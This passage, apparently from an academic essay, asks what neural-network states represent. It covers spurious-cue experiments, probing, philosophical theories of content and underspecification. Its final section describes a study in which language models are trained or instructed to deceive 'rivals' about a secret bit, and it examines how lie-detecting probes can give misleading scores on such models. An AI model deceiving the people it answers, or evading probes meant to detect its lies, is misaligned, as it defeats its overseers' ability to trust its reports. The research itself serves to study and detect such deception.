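In other cases the original output seems to ignore the intended property altogether. The Dominoes datasets stack two pictures, a handwritten 0 or 1 above something harder to classify, such as a 7 or a 9. The lower picture determines the label. When the upper digit matched the label perfectly in training, networks followed that digit and scored 0% on their worst group. Blanking out the upper half is a flawed test because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0. Refitting the last layer avoids this problem, and the refitted layer distinguished 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy.

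### Shape in networks that follow texture

Images in which shape and texture conflict provide another test of the view. Researchers can use software to repaint a photograph of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, tend to classify these images by texture, and researchers can then use a probe to test whether the networks also encode the shape.

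Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, froze two ImageNet networks and trained linear probes to classify either the shape or the texture of these images. There were 16 classes of each, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. The probe results below are from the convolutional layers, before the final pooling or classification layers.

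| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer matches the shape | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| Network's answer matches the texture | 32.1% | 41.1% |
| Probe names the shape correctly | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe names the texture correctly | 65.6% | 80.9% |

In AlexNet, a probe could decode shape better than texture, although the network's own answers favored texture. However, the comparison favors the probe, because only the probe was trained on repainted images. Some of the gap could reflect the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

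Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers and after ResNet-50's pooling step, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. Hermann and colleagues infer that the classification layers remove shape information.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked at where this information builds up before that point. They compared a neuron's activations on pairs of images that share a shape but not a texture, and on pairs that share a texture but not a shape. A neuron that encodes shape should respond similarly to both images in a same-shape pair. From the correlation ρ across many pairs, they estimated a lower bound on the information that the two activations share:

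MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

They used the correlations to divide each layer's neurons among shape, texture and everything else. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, shape's share rose from 12.5% in the first of five stages to 17.0% in the last, while texture's fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. Training on repainted images instead raised shape's share of the last stage to 26.2%, and most of the change occurred in that stage. These shares are estimates of relative importance, since one neuron can respond to both properties. The shares are consistent with the loss that Hermann and colleagues found, because the fifth stage comes before the pooling step.

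Islam and colleagues then trained small readouts on the frozen activations to mark which pixels belong to an object. They scored each prediction by dividing its overlap with the true area by the total area the two cover. The readout scored 79.8 on the ImageNet network, compared with 82.2 when the whole network was trained on this task and 58.0 when the network had random weights. About 97% of the final score was already present after ten of the 90 passes through the training data.

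But a silhouette locates an object without identifying it. On repainted images, the score for outlining objects was 45.7, but the score for also giving each pixel the right class was only 8.5. The readouts were apparently trained on ordinary photographs, which may partly explain the lower score. Even so, an accurate outline is poor evidence that a network could classify objects by shape.

Last-layer retraining tests that ability more directly. When a standard ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture of a conflict image, it matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the network's last layer on repainted ImageNet photographs, which raised the figure to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on repainted photographs raised the rate of shape matches to 81.4%. The standard network's final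 features therefore contain some usable information about shape, but much less than a network can learn to extract.

### What training enhances and suppresses

A probe can succeed on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A probe could identify either letter from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A researcher therefore has to compare the trained network with an untrained one to show that training created an encoding.

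Hermann and Lampinen made this comparison on the letters and on images whose shapes, textures and colors varied independently. Training a network to name one property made that property easier for probes to read, unless they could already read it almost perfectly from the untrained network. The other properties became harder to read, though probes still did better than chance.

When two properties always predicted the same label, color remained much easier to decode from the network than shape, and shape easier than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less favored property was harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. This is a problem for the second view, because training on a perfect correlation can weaken the information that a probe is later used to detect.

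Hermann and Lampinen's clearest counterexample uses strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string contains an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contains a difficult feature that depends on whether certain digits differ and requires at least one hidden layer. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure how much the network used each feature, they tested it on data in which only one of them was informative.

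Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task. They could read the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible, nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still read individual digits about 80% of the time, so the network had partly kept the information needed to compute the difficult feature but no longer combined it. Here the shortcut view is right about the hidden layers as well as the output.

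### Features that retraining cannot recover

The networks in the main Waterbirds experiment had also learned from ImageNet first. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting the last layer raised it only to 53.9%, close to guessing. Refitting the last layer of a network trained only on ImageNet gave 88.7%. Most of the ability to recognize the birds in the main experiment must therefore come from the ImageNet training. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Waterbirds has too few training images for a network to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, a much larger dataset, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% without any earlier training.

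How long a network has trained may matter too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that if a misleading feature is strong and frequent enough, a network learns it faster than the intended feature and tends to ignore the intended feature at first. An experimenter who examines a network early in training could therefore find less of the intended feature to recover.

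Even well-learned features can be hard to separate at the last layer. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied dominoes with a handwritten digit next to a color photograph, where the photograph determined the label. They replaced each half in turn with the same half of another image and measured how much the network's output changed:

core effect = E<sub>photo</sub> / (E<sub>photo</sub> + E<sub>digit</sub>)

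Each *E* is the size of the change from replacing that half, and the ratio is an average over images. The ratio was 95.6% for a network trained with no correlation between digit and label, and 69.9% for one trained with the correlation. Refitting the second network's last layer raised its ratio only to 81.6%.

Chew and Wang traced the remaining dependence on the digit to pooling. Before pooling, each feature has a separate value at every position in the image, and most of these values depended almost entirely on either the digit or the photograph. Averaging them produced features that depended on both, so the last layer could not reduce the digit's influence without losing information about the photograph. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a trainable weighting of positions and fitted it together with the last layer on balanced data, which raised the core effect to 95.2%. When they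 fitted the same components to predict the digit, the core effect fell to 6.1%. The frozen activations could therefore support either a classifier that follows almost only the photograph or one that follows almost only the digit.

Their method did not improve on last-layer retraining when the cue and the intended property occupied the same pixels, as with colored digits. It also did not fix features that the network had learned poorly. When the network was trained on Waterbirds from random weights, accuracy on the rare groups was 67.4% with ordinary training, 73.3% after last-layer retraining and 74.6% with their method.

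### From encoding to competence

Successful retraining does not show that the original network could already recognize waterbirds and merely expressed this ability badly, because the refitted layer may combine many features that are each only weakly related to the property. Suppose that 401 features each point to the right answer for 55% of images, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote among them would be right about 98% of the time. Real features make correlated errors, which reduces the benefit, but the last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 features as input.

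Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the simple digits, 0 and 1, then refitted the last layer to classify the lower half of the dominoes. These networks had no reason to learn about the lower pictures during their original training, yet their accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s and 92.1% for coats and dresses, though only 61.4% for cars and trucks. The network trained on complete dominoes did clearly better on the 7s and 9s, at 99%. For the other two pairs, training on complete dominoes with a perfect correlation gave no clear advantage, so successful decoding there is no evidence that the network had learned the intended property. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the networks trained on complete dominoes did better on all three pairs.

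The balanced data also supplies information that the original network lacked. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that retraining helps even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. They found evidence against their first hypothesis, which was that training squeezes the features of each class together around its most common group and that fresh images escape this effect. The features had not collapsed in this way even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

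They then varied the balance of the training set and the retraining set separately, with the amount of data fixed. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the original training data. Networks with a last layer retrained at a given balance scored much like whole networks trained at that balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. This supports the claim that networks learn good features even from unbalanced data. It also shows that the information about which features people intended the network to follow comes from the examples in the balanced set, not from retraining itself.

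Decoding also doesn't show whether the network uses the property. An activation functions as a sign of a waterbird within the network only if later steps respond to it in a way that suits waterbirds. Unlike a probe's accuracy on shape, the gray-background test gives some evidence of this for Waterbirds, because the network's own last layer gave the right answers.

### Intervening on the activations

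An intervention could test whether the original network responds to the information that the new layer reads. Let *h* be the features of an image, and let *v* be the original last layer's weights for "waterbird" minus its weights for "landbird". Let *w* be the corresponding difference in the refitted layer. Moving *h* a distance *d* along *w* changes the original network's preference for "waterbird" by

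*d* (*v*·*w*) / ‖*w*‖

If *v* and *w* are at right angles, the change is zero, and the original network does not use the direction that the new layer reads. If their dot product is positive, the original network uses that direction, though the background can still outweigh it. An experimenter can calculate this directly at the last layer, but in an earlier layer has to make the change and run the rest of the network, because later steps may amplify, cancel or transform it.

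The direction *w* may also include weights that cancel out the background, so moving along it could change information about both the bird and the scene. An experimenter should therefore check that a separate probe for the background gives the same reading before and after the move, and that an equally large move in a random direction has less effect on the answer.

The experiments on shape come close to this test but don't carry it out. Islam and colleagues kept only the neurons most specific to shape or only those most specific to texture. In the ImageNet network, the texture neurons gave better outlines of objects than the shape neurons, while in the network trained on repainted images, the shape neurons did better. But a newly trained readout produced the outlines, so the results show which neurons hold useful information, not which ones the original classifier responds to. Chew and Wang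 measured effects on the network's own output, but they did so by changing the images, which alters every activation that depends on them.

Even a positive result would not show that the direction represents being a waterbird, because balancing the backgrounds leaves other correlates in place, such as webbed feet or a certain kind of bill.

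## The view that training history and task fix what a cluster represents

Decorrelation and intervention can show what an internal state responds to, but not what makes it represent waterbirds instead of webbed feet. Philosophers call this the question of content. According to the third view, the answer depends partly on how the state developed and what task it serves. The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed this view for small neural networks in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007) is a later article on the same proposal.

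### Clusters as vehicles

Shea starts with the vehicles of representation. He wants a description that leaves out individual weights but still captures how a network works, can apply to different networks trained on the same task, and helps explain why they classify new inputs correctly. A full list of a network's weights predicts everything it will do, but it can't explain why two networks both learn the same task, since networks that start from different random weights usually end up with very different ones.

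Shea argues that clusters in a hidden layer meet these requirements. If two inputs produce the activation vectors *h* and *h*′, and the next layer's weights form the matrix *W*, the signals reaching the next layer differ by *W*(*h* − *h*′). This difference is usually small when the vectors are close together, so later layers process the two inputs similarly, but large weights can magnify it. For cases where the position within a cluster affects later processing, he adds a second, finer level of description.

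His main example is NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to convert English spelling into speech sounds. They recorded the hidden-layer activations for many inputs, grouped each input with its nearest neighbor, then grouped the nearest pairs, and so on until they had a tree. The tree divided broadly into vowels and consonants. The task was to identify individual sounds, so the network had made an intermediate classification.

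Different networks can also arrive at the same arrangement. Shea cites an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained networks to sort 627 color samples into five colors. Each network received the samples in one of four encodings and had one to ten hidden neurons. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell ranked all pairs of samples by their distance in the hidden layer. The rankings were similar across all networks with at least three hidden neurons.

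But similar arrangements don't show what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* about comparisons between today's large models, which also measure whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. Two networks that had both learned to sort photographs by the presence of grass would also treat the same photographs as similar.

### Clusters or single neurons

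Many researchers instead treat each hidden neuron as a vehicle and look for properties shared by the inputs that activate it. Shea objects that this often yields a complicated list of alternatives. Adding a neuron to the layer would also change the content of every activation pattern, and the contents rarely match between networks.

The best-known neuron that seemed to represent unrelated features is in the image model InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata (October 2026), argued that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape found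 in both cats and cars. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Findings on language models suggest the same. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as features extracted with sparse autoencoders.

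Not everyone accepts Cammarata's broader conclusions. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally.

If most neurons have one main job, Shea's objection about lists is much weaker, but single neurons still may not be the right vehicles. A companion paper to Cammarata's essay tested how few neurons a language model needs for each token (a word or part of a word). As inneratom-ai describes it, the researchers kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons and switched off the rest, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. That is a small share of the neurons, but it still means that hundreds work together. In tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models needed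 more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The two kinds of vehicle are also compatible, because a cluster can be a region in which a few particular neurons are strongly active. Shea treats a cluster that lines up with a single neuron as a special case. His requirement that different networks can share vehicles still favors clusters, because a neuron in one network may not have a counterpart in another.

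Finding a neuron with a single function doesn't settle what it represents either. The V shape is a proximal cue for both cats and cars, and a neuron that responds to it might represent the shape or something the shape indicates. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a component inside a model and for a property of the input. This makes it easy to mistake a discovery about a model's components for one about what they represent.

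### When a cluster has content

The weights already determine what a network does, so it may seem unnecessary to say that its clusters represent anything. Shea's reason for doing so is that trained networks often classify new samples correctly. The input values of these samples differ from those of every training sample, yet the samples fall into existing clusters. Unless this is luck, the new and old samples must have something in common that the network responds to. He therefore attributes content to clusters under four conditions:

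1. The network correctly classifies some samples whose input values differ from those in the training set.
2. These samples fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training samples.
3. They do so in virtue of sharing some property with the training samples in those clusters.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

Shea finds a cluster's content by looking at the training samples that fall into the cluster and that the trained network classifies correctly. The content is the property that is "common to and distinctive of" these samples, compared with the layer's other clusters. The property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to whether a sample has the properties that the outputs represent.

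In NETtalk, the samples in one cluster are all vowels. They are also all speech sounds, but so are the samples in the consonant cluster, so being a speech sound doesn't distinguish the two. Being a vowel is constitutively relevant to the output, because it is part of what makes a sound the particular sound it is. The cluster therefore represents that the current input is a vowel.

"Vowel or doorbell" fits the samples just as well as "vowel" does. Shea excludes such combinations by admitting only natural properties, roughly those that can figure in a law of nature, and he leaves other areas of philosophy to decide which properties are natural. His definition relies heavily on this distinction between natural and other properties to give a single answer.

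A network's training history determines where its clusters lie and which samples fix their content, while its task determines which properties are relevant. In networks that learn from labels, people decide what each output stands for, so Shea accepts that the content of the hidden layers derives from human intentions.

### Mistakes and the tank story

Because the training samples fix which property a cluster represents, a later sample can fall into the cluster without having that property. For example, if a consonant falls into the vowel cluster, the hidden layer misrepresents it as a vowel. The output will usually be wrong too, although later layers may happen to correct the mistake.

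Shea contrasts such isolated mistakes with the failure of a whole network. In a well-known story, researchers trained a network to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. It failed completely on a new batch. In the training set, all the tank photographs had been taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. Shea takes the story to show that a network fails on new samples when it responds to the wrong property, and that success on new samples is evidence that it responds to the right one.

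The story may be a legend, since no first-hand account is known. Shea takes it from a 1993 book by the philosopher Andy Clark and attributes the work to researchers at the Stanford Research Institute who never published it. Other versions have sunny and cloudy days instead of morning and afternoon. The argument doesn't depend on the story, because the COVID-19 networks that relied on laterality markers are a documented case of the same kind.

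In the tank story, the four conditions imply that the hidden layer's clusters have no content, even though the network's output does. New photographs from the original two sessions would presumably have met the first three conditions, with the light as the shared property. The fourth fails because the light has no causal or constitutive connection with whether a photograph contains a tank. The output still means "tank" because the researchers intended it to, so the network's answers on the new batch were false claims about tanks, not accurate reports of the light.

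### Toads and cardboard strips

Animals have no builders to decide what their brain states mean, so philosophers have proposed other things that could determine it. Their proposals also apply to neural networks, and lead to different interpretations of a cue-conflict trial.

The simplest proposal, the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever causes it. This theory counts every error as a correct representation of something broader, which is called the **disjunction problem**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the state, so the theory implies that the state means "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person made no mistake.

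The **distality problem** arises because causes come in chains. A cow reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to a brain state. Every link helps to cause the state, so the theory gives no reason why the state should be about the cow instead of the retinal image.

For example, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved cardboard strips past toads and recorded their responses. When a strip moved lengthwise, as a worm does, the toads turned toward it and snapped. They largely ignored the same strip when it stood upright and moved sideways. T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain show a similar preference.

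The two presentations form a counterfactual pair, because only the strip's orientation relative to its movement changes. The lengthways strip is also a conflict input, since it moves like a worm but isn't food. The experiments therefore show what the cells respond to, but philosophers who accept the results still disagree about what the firing represents. Garson lists three candidates in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*: a worm, an edible snack, and a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. All three concern the object in front of the toad, so choosing between them is a separate problem from distality.

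**Informational theories** base content on statistics. In Fred Dretske's original version of 1981, a state carries the information that something is the case only if the state makes it certain, which leaves no room for error. Later versions compare probabilities instead. As Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, summarize one of them, a state *R*<sub>i</sub> represents *S*<sub>i</sub> if, for every alternative *j*,

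*P*(*R*<sub>i</sub> | *S*<sub>i</sub>) > *P*(*R*<sub>i</sub> | *S*<sub>j</sub>) and *P*(*S*<sub>i</sub> | *R*<sub>i</sub>) > *P*(*S*<sub>i</sub> | *R*<sub>j</sub>)

In other words, *S*<sub>i</sub> triggers the state more reliably than anything else does, and the state is better evidence of *S*<sub>i</sub> than any other state is.

Artiga and Sebastián's counterexample involves droneflies, harmless insects that look like bees. Suppose a predator's state occurs in response to 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and 40% of these insects are bees. Then only 40% of the state's occurrences are responses to bees. The state makes the predator avoid the insect, which makes sense only if the state represents something dangerous. But bees don't trigger it more reliably than droneflies, so the theory doesn't imply that it represents bees. They also argue that such theories favor proximal contents, such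 as the retinal image.

Teleosemantic theories add the idea of function, which is usually what natural selection or learning preserved a state or mechanism for doing. Error is then possible because a state can fail to perform its function. The main versions differ in where they locate the function.

In Karen Neander's producer-based version, a state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. A toad's visual system can't detect nutrients, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to them. Neander therefore takes the firing to represent the visible configuration. To solve the distality problem, she points to an asymmetry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the system responds to the retinal image as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

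Ruth Millikan's version is consumer-based, meaning that content depends on the system that uses the state, here the one that makes the toad snap. On her view, the state represents what had to be true when snapping helped the toad's ancestors survive. There had to be food, so the state represents food. An objection is that other conditions also had to hold, such as the food being free of infection and no hungry crow standing nearby, and it seems wrong to include all of these in the content.

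| Theory | What T5(2) firing represents | Firing at a lengthways strip |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Whatever the firing depends on most closely, such as the visible configuration or the retinal image | Correct |
| Producer-based | A small elongated object moving along its longest axis | Correct |
| Consumer-based | Food | Error |

In 1986 Dretske offered another solution to the distality problem, which Garson defends. If several different stimuli can each produce the same state, the state isn't about any one of them, and the obvious candidate for what it represents is the object they all signal. For example, a kangaroo rat may recognize a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Its state doesn't represent "this sight or that sound" either, because the rat could also learn to recognize the snake's smell, so there is no fixed list of stimuli for the state to represent. On this view, if an animal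 has only one way of detecting something, the state it produces has no determinate distal content.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds a dilemma in Dretske's theory. If a state must correlate perfectly with its content during learning, the theory assumes conditions that real learners almost never meet. If a weaker correlation is enough, many properties qualify and the content is indeterminate again. Buckner proposes instead that a state's content is whatever the state tends to track better as the system corrects its own prediction errors. This proposal suits animals that keep learning, but an image classifier with fixed weights no longer corrects itself.

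Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, also explains representation in terms of function. Systems can acquire functions through natural selection, through learning with feedback, or by contributing to an organism's persistence. A state's content comes from the relation to the world, such as a correlation, that directly explains how the system performs its task. Training on labeled photographs is plausibly a form of learning with feedback, so a network could have content that does not derive from its builders.

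But this makes history essential to content. Landau and Keren discuss the standard objection, based on the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by chance in a lightning strike. Shea accepts that the copy would have no settled content at first, and would acquire it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results.

### A cluster trained only on cows on grass

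Suppose that in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every other animal stands on sand. The trained network answers correctly, and the photographs of cows form one cluster. Every photograph in that cluster shows both a cow and grass, and no photograph in the other clusters shows either. Both properties are therefore common to the cluster's members and distinctive of them, and only Shea's relevance requirement can separate the two.

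Being a cow counts as relevant under the definition, because it is the property that the output represents. Grass is harder to judge, because cows eat it and so it is causally connected to where they are, but it doesn't make an animal a cow. On a strict reading of "relevant", grass doesn't count, and under the definition the cluster represents "cow". A tag naming a photograph's source, like the one in the horse photographs, wouldn't count as relevant on any reading.

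Taken alone, the strict reading assigns content too liberally, because it would give the content "cow" even to a cluster that responds only to grass. A network that had learned about cows and one that had learned nothing about them could then have clusters with the same content. Millikan's approach may have the same result, since the label "cow" was correct in training because the animal was a cow, regardless of what the network responded to.

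Shea's third condition prevents this by requiring that new photographs fall into the cluster *in virtue of* the property they share with the training photographs. That is a causal claim, which conflict photographs can test. The test has four possible results, and the last column gives my reading of the conditions in a form any experimenter could apply.

| Cow on sand falls into the cluster | Other animal on grass falls into the cluster | What membership depends on | Content |
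|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The animal | Cow |
| Yes | Yes | Either one | Disputed: perhaps cow, with grass as one sign of it |
| No | Yes | The grass | Grass if it counts as relevant, otherwise none |
| No | No | Both together | Unsettled |

The second row is where this view differs most from the shortcut view. Suppose a horse on grass and a cow on sand both fall into the cluster. On the shortcut view, the horse shows that the network detects grass. But Dretske's argument suggests that the network has two ways of detecting cows, just as the rat has two ways of detecting a snake. Training made grass a sign of a cow because it always accompanied one. The cluster's response to the horse then wrongly indicates a cow rather than correctly indicating grass.

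This interpretation is much less plausible in the third row. If images of cows on sand never fall into the cluster, an image needs grass to fall into it, and nothing in the network's behavior favors "cow" as what the cluster represents. The only reason to say that the network mistook the horse for a cow would then be that people wanted it to learn to recognize cows. Their intention is enough to make the output wrong, because they decided what the output means, but it isn't enough to make the cluster represent cows.

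A single conflict trial can't distinguish these two rows, because the horse on grass falls into the cluster in both. The experimenter also needs to test the cow on sand. They should check the cluster as well as the output, since later layers can change the answer. Even the first row rules out only grass, so the cluster might still respond to another cue, such as horns.

Exceptions in the training data further complicate the definition, because Shea leaves out training samples that the network still gets wrong. In Waterbirds, if a network misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land, only waterbirds on water would count toward its waterbird cluster, and they would all share a water background. If it classified the 56 correctly and they fell into the same cluster, the samples would no longer all share that background. But the network might have memorized those photographs, so researchers would still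 need to test it on new waterbirds on land to find out whether the cluster responds to the bird.

On this view, experiments on a network can't fully settle what a cluster represents. Two teams could train identical networks on the same photographs of cows on grass and other animals on sand, in the same order and from the same starting weights. One team wants a cow detector and the other a grass detector. The correct answers are the same for every training photograph, so the two networks end up with identical weights. Both networks answer "yes" when shown a horse on grass, which is wrong for the first team and right for the second. No test of the networks could detect this difference, because it lies in the tasks the teams set.

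## The view that training data can leave the tracked property undetermined

The two teams could train identical networks because "cow" and "grass" were correct for exactly the same photographs. The fourth view starts from this kind of agreement. Suppose that two sets of labels, *y* and *z*, match on every training example. Then every possible setting of the weights θ has the same total error under both:

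Σ<sub>i</sub> loss(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>i</sub> loss(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *z*<sub>i</sub>)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error, so the labels can't train the network to detect the cow rather than the grass, however many photographs there are. On this view, the labels don't determine which of the two the learned state detects.

### Networks that differ only by random seed

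The labels can also leave much about a model undetermined when nobody has two particular properties in mind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but the models may behave very differently outside that domain.

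An epidemic model shows how this can happen. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − γ, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Suppose the early data show growth at a rate of 0.2 per day. These data fit both β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5 with γ = 0.3. But in the standard model, the first pair implies that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 9%. More data from the same early weeks would not help us choose between the two pairs.

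Which property a neural network tracks can depend on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of artificially degraded images. This variation shows that the networks learned different functions, but it doesn't show which cue each one relied on.

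If every bird in Waterbirds matched its background, a classifier that used only the bird could do as well in training as one that used only the background. A developer could then require the classifier to use the bird without losing accuracy on the training distribution. This underspecification differs from the problem in the usual version of Waterbirds, where using the background helps a classifier do better in training.

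### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studies probes that developers hope to use as lie detectors, in a case where the experimenter knows exactly which labels agree. If a probe for the truth scores below chance on a model that has learned to deceive, the model may seem to have hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

In the game, a system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt specifies which value each letter stands for. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial.

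Each trial has four labels. The table shows them for a trial where the flag is set to 1 and the model must answer L for 0 and K for 1.

| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Model's actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Changing the letters separates the prescribed letter from the prescribed answer, even among ally trials. But the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A researcher who fits a probe on ally trials could equally call it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe, because the activations and labels would be identical either way.

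If the model never makes a mistake, its answer always matches the prescribed one. A probe that seems to track the prescribed answer might then be tracking the model's own answer instead.

### Why the two scores must sum to one

Take a probe fitted on ally trials and score it on rival trials, first as a detector of the true bit and then as a detector of the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs always sum to one, for the following reasons:

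1. On ally trials, the two labels are equal. Fitting a probe to either one is the same calculation, so it gives the same probe, which assigns a single score *s* to each rival trial.
2. To compute the AUROC for the true bit, pair every rival trial *i* whose bit is 1 with every rival trial *j* whose bit is 0. The AUROC is the share of pairs with *s*<sub>i</sub> > *s*<sub>j</sub>, plus half the share of ties.
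3. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. The pairs stay the same, but *j* is now the positive case, so the AUROC is the share with *s*<sub>j</sub> > *s*<sub>i</sub>, plus half the share of ties.
4. Every pair has *s*<sub>i</sub> > *s*<sub>j</sub>, *s*<sub>j</sub> > *s*<sub>i</sub> or a tie, so the two AUROCs add up to 1.

For example, suppose two trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial whose bit is 1 has the higher score in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

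The equation holds for any model and any layer, so confirming it only checks the software. It also means that an AUROC of 0.01 for the truth is an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer, which is what a probe that tracks the prescribed answer should produce. The low score alone therefore can't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

### Fitting the probe on both kinds of trial

To separate the labels, Jayabahu fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, labeling each trial with the true bit. The main test used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model that Jayabahu trained with rewards until it answered every rival trial falsely. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on new rival trials across three training runs. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs.

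The next table includes other models. Some learned from rewards, and others simply had an instruction to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
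| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give rivals the same value whatever the bit was, which made about half of those answers false. Probes fitted on these models' ally trials ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, even though the true bit and the prescribed answer were just as aliased in the fitting data. The two rewarded Llama models had the same starting weights and task, and differed only in training step size and batch size. Aliasing can therefore lead to a reversed score but doesn't always do so, and the property a probe tracks also depends on the model's activations.

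The perfect scores are weaker evidence about aliasing than they look, because the second probe had about twice as many examples as the first (700 instead of about 350), including rival trials labeled with the truth. The result shows that a linear probe can recover the true bit from these activations, but Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The remedy also requires labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

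Stating the bit in the prompt creates another alias. "The flag is 1" and "the system prompt contains the value 1" agree on both ally and rival trials, so the second probe might read a stored copy of the input. To test this, Jayabahu used prompts that state two quantities and a rule for comparing them, so the model had to infer the bit. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to use rewards to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit failed.

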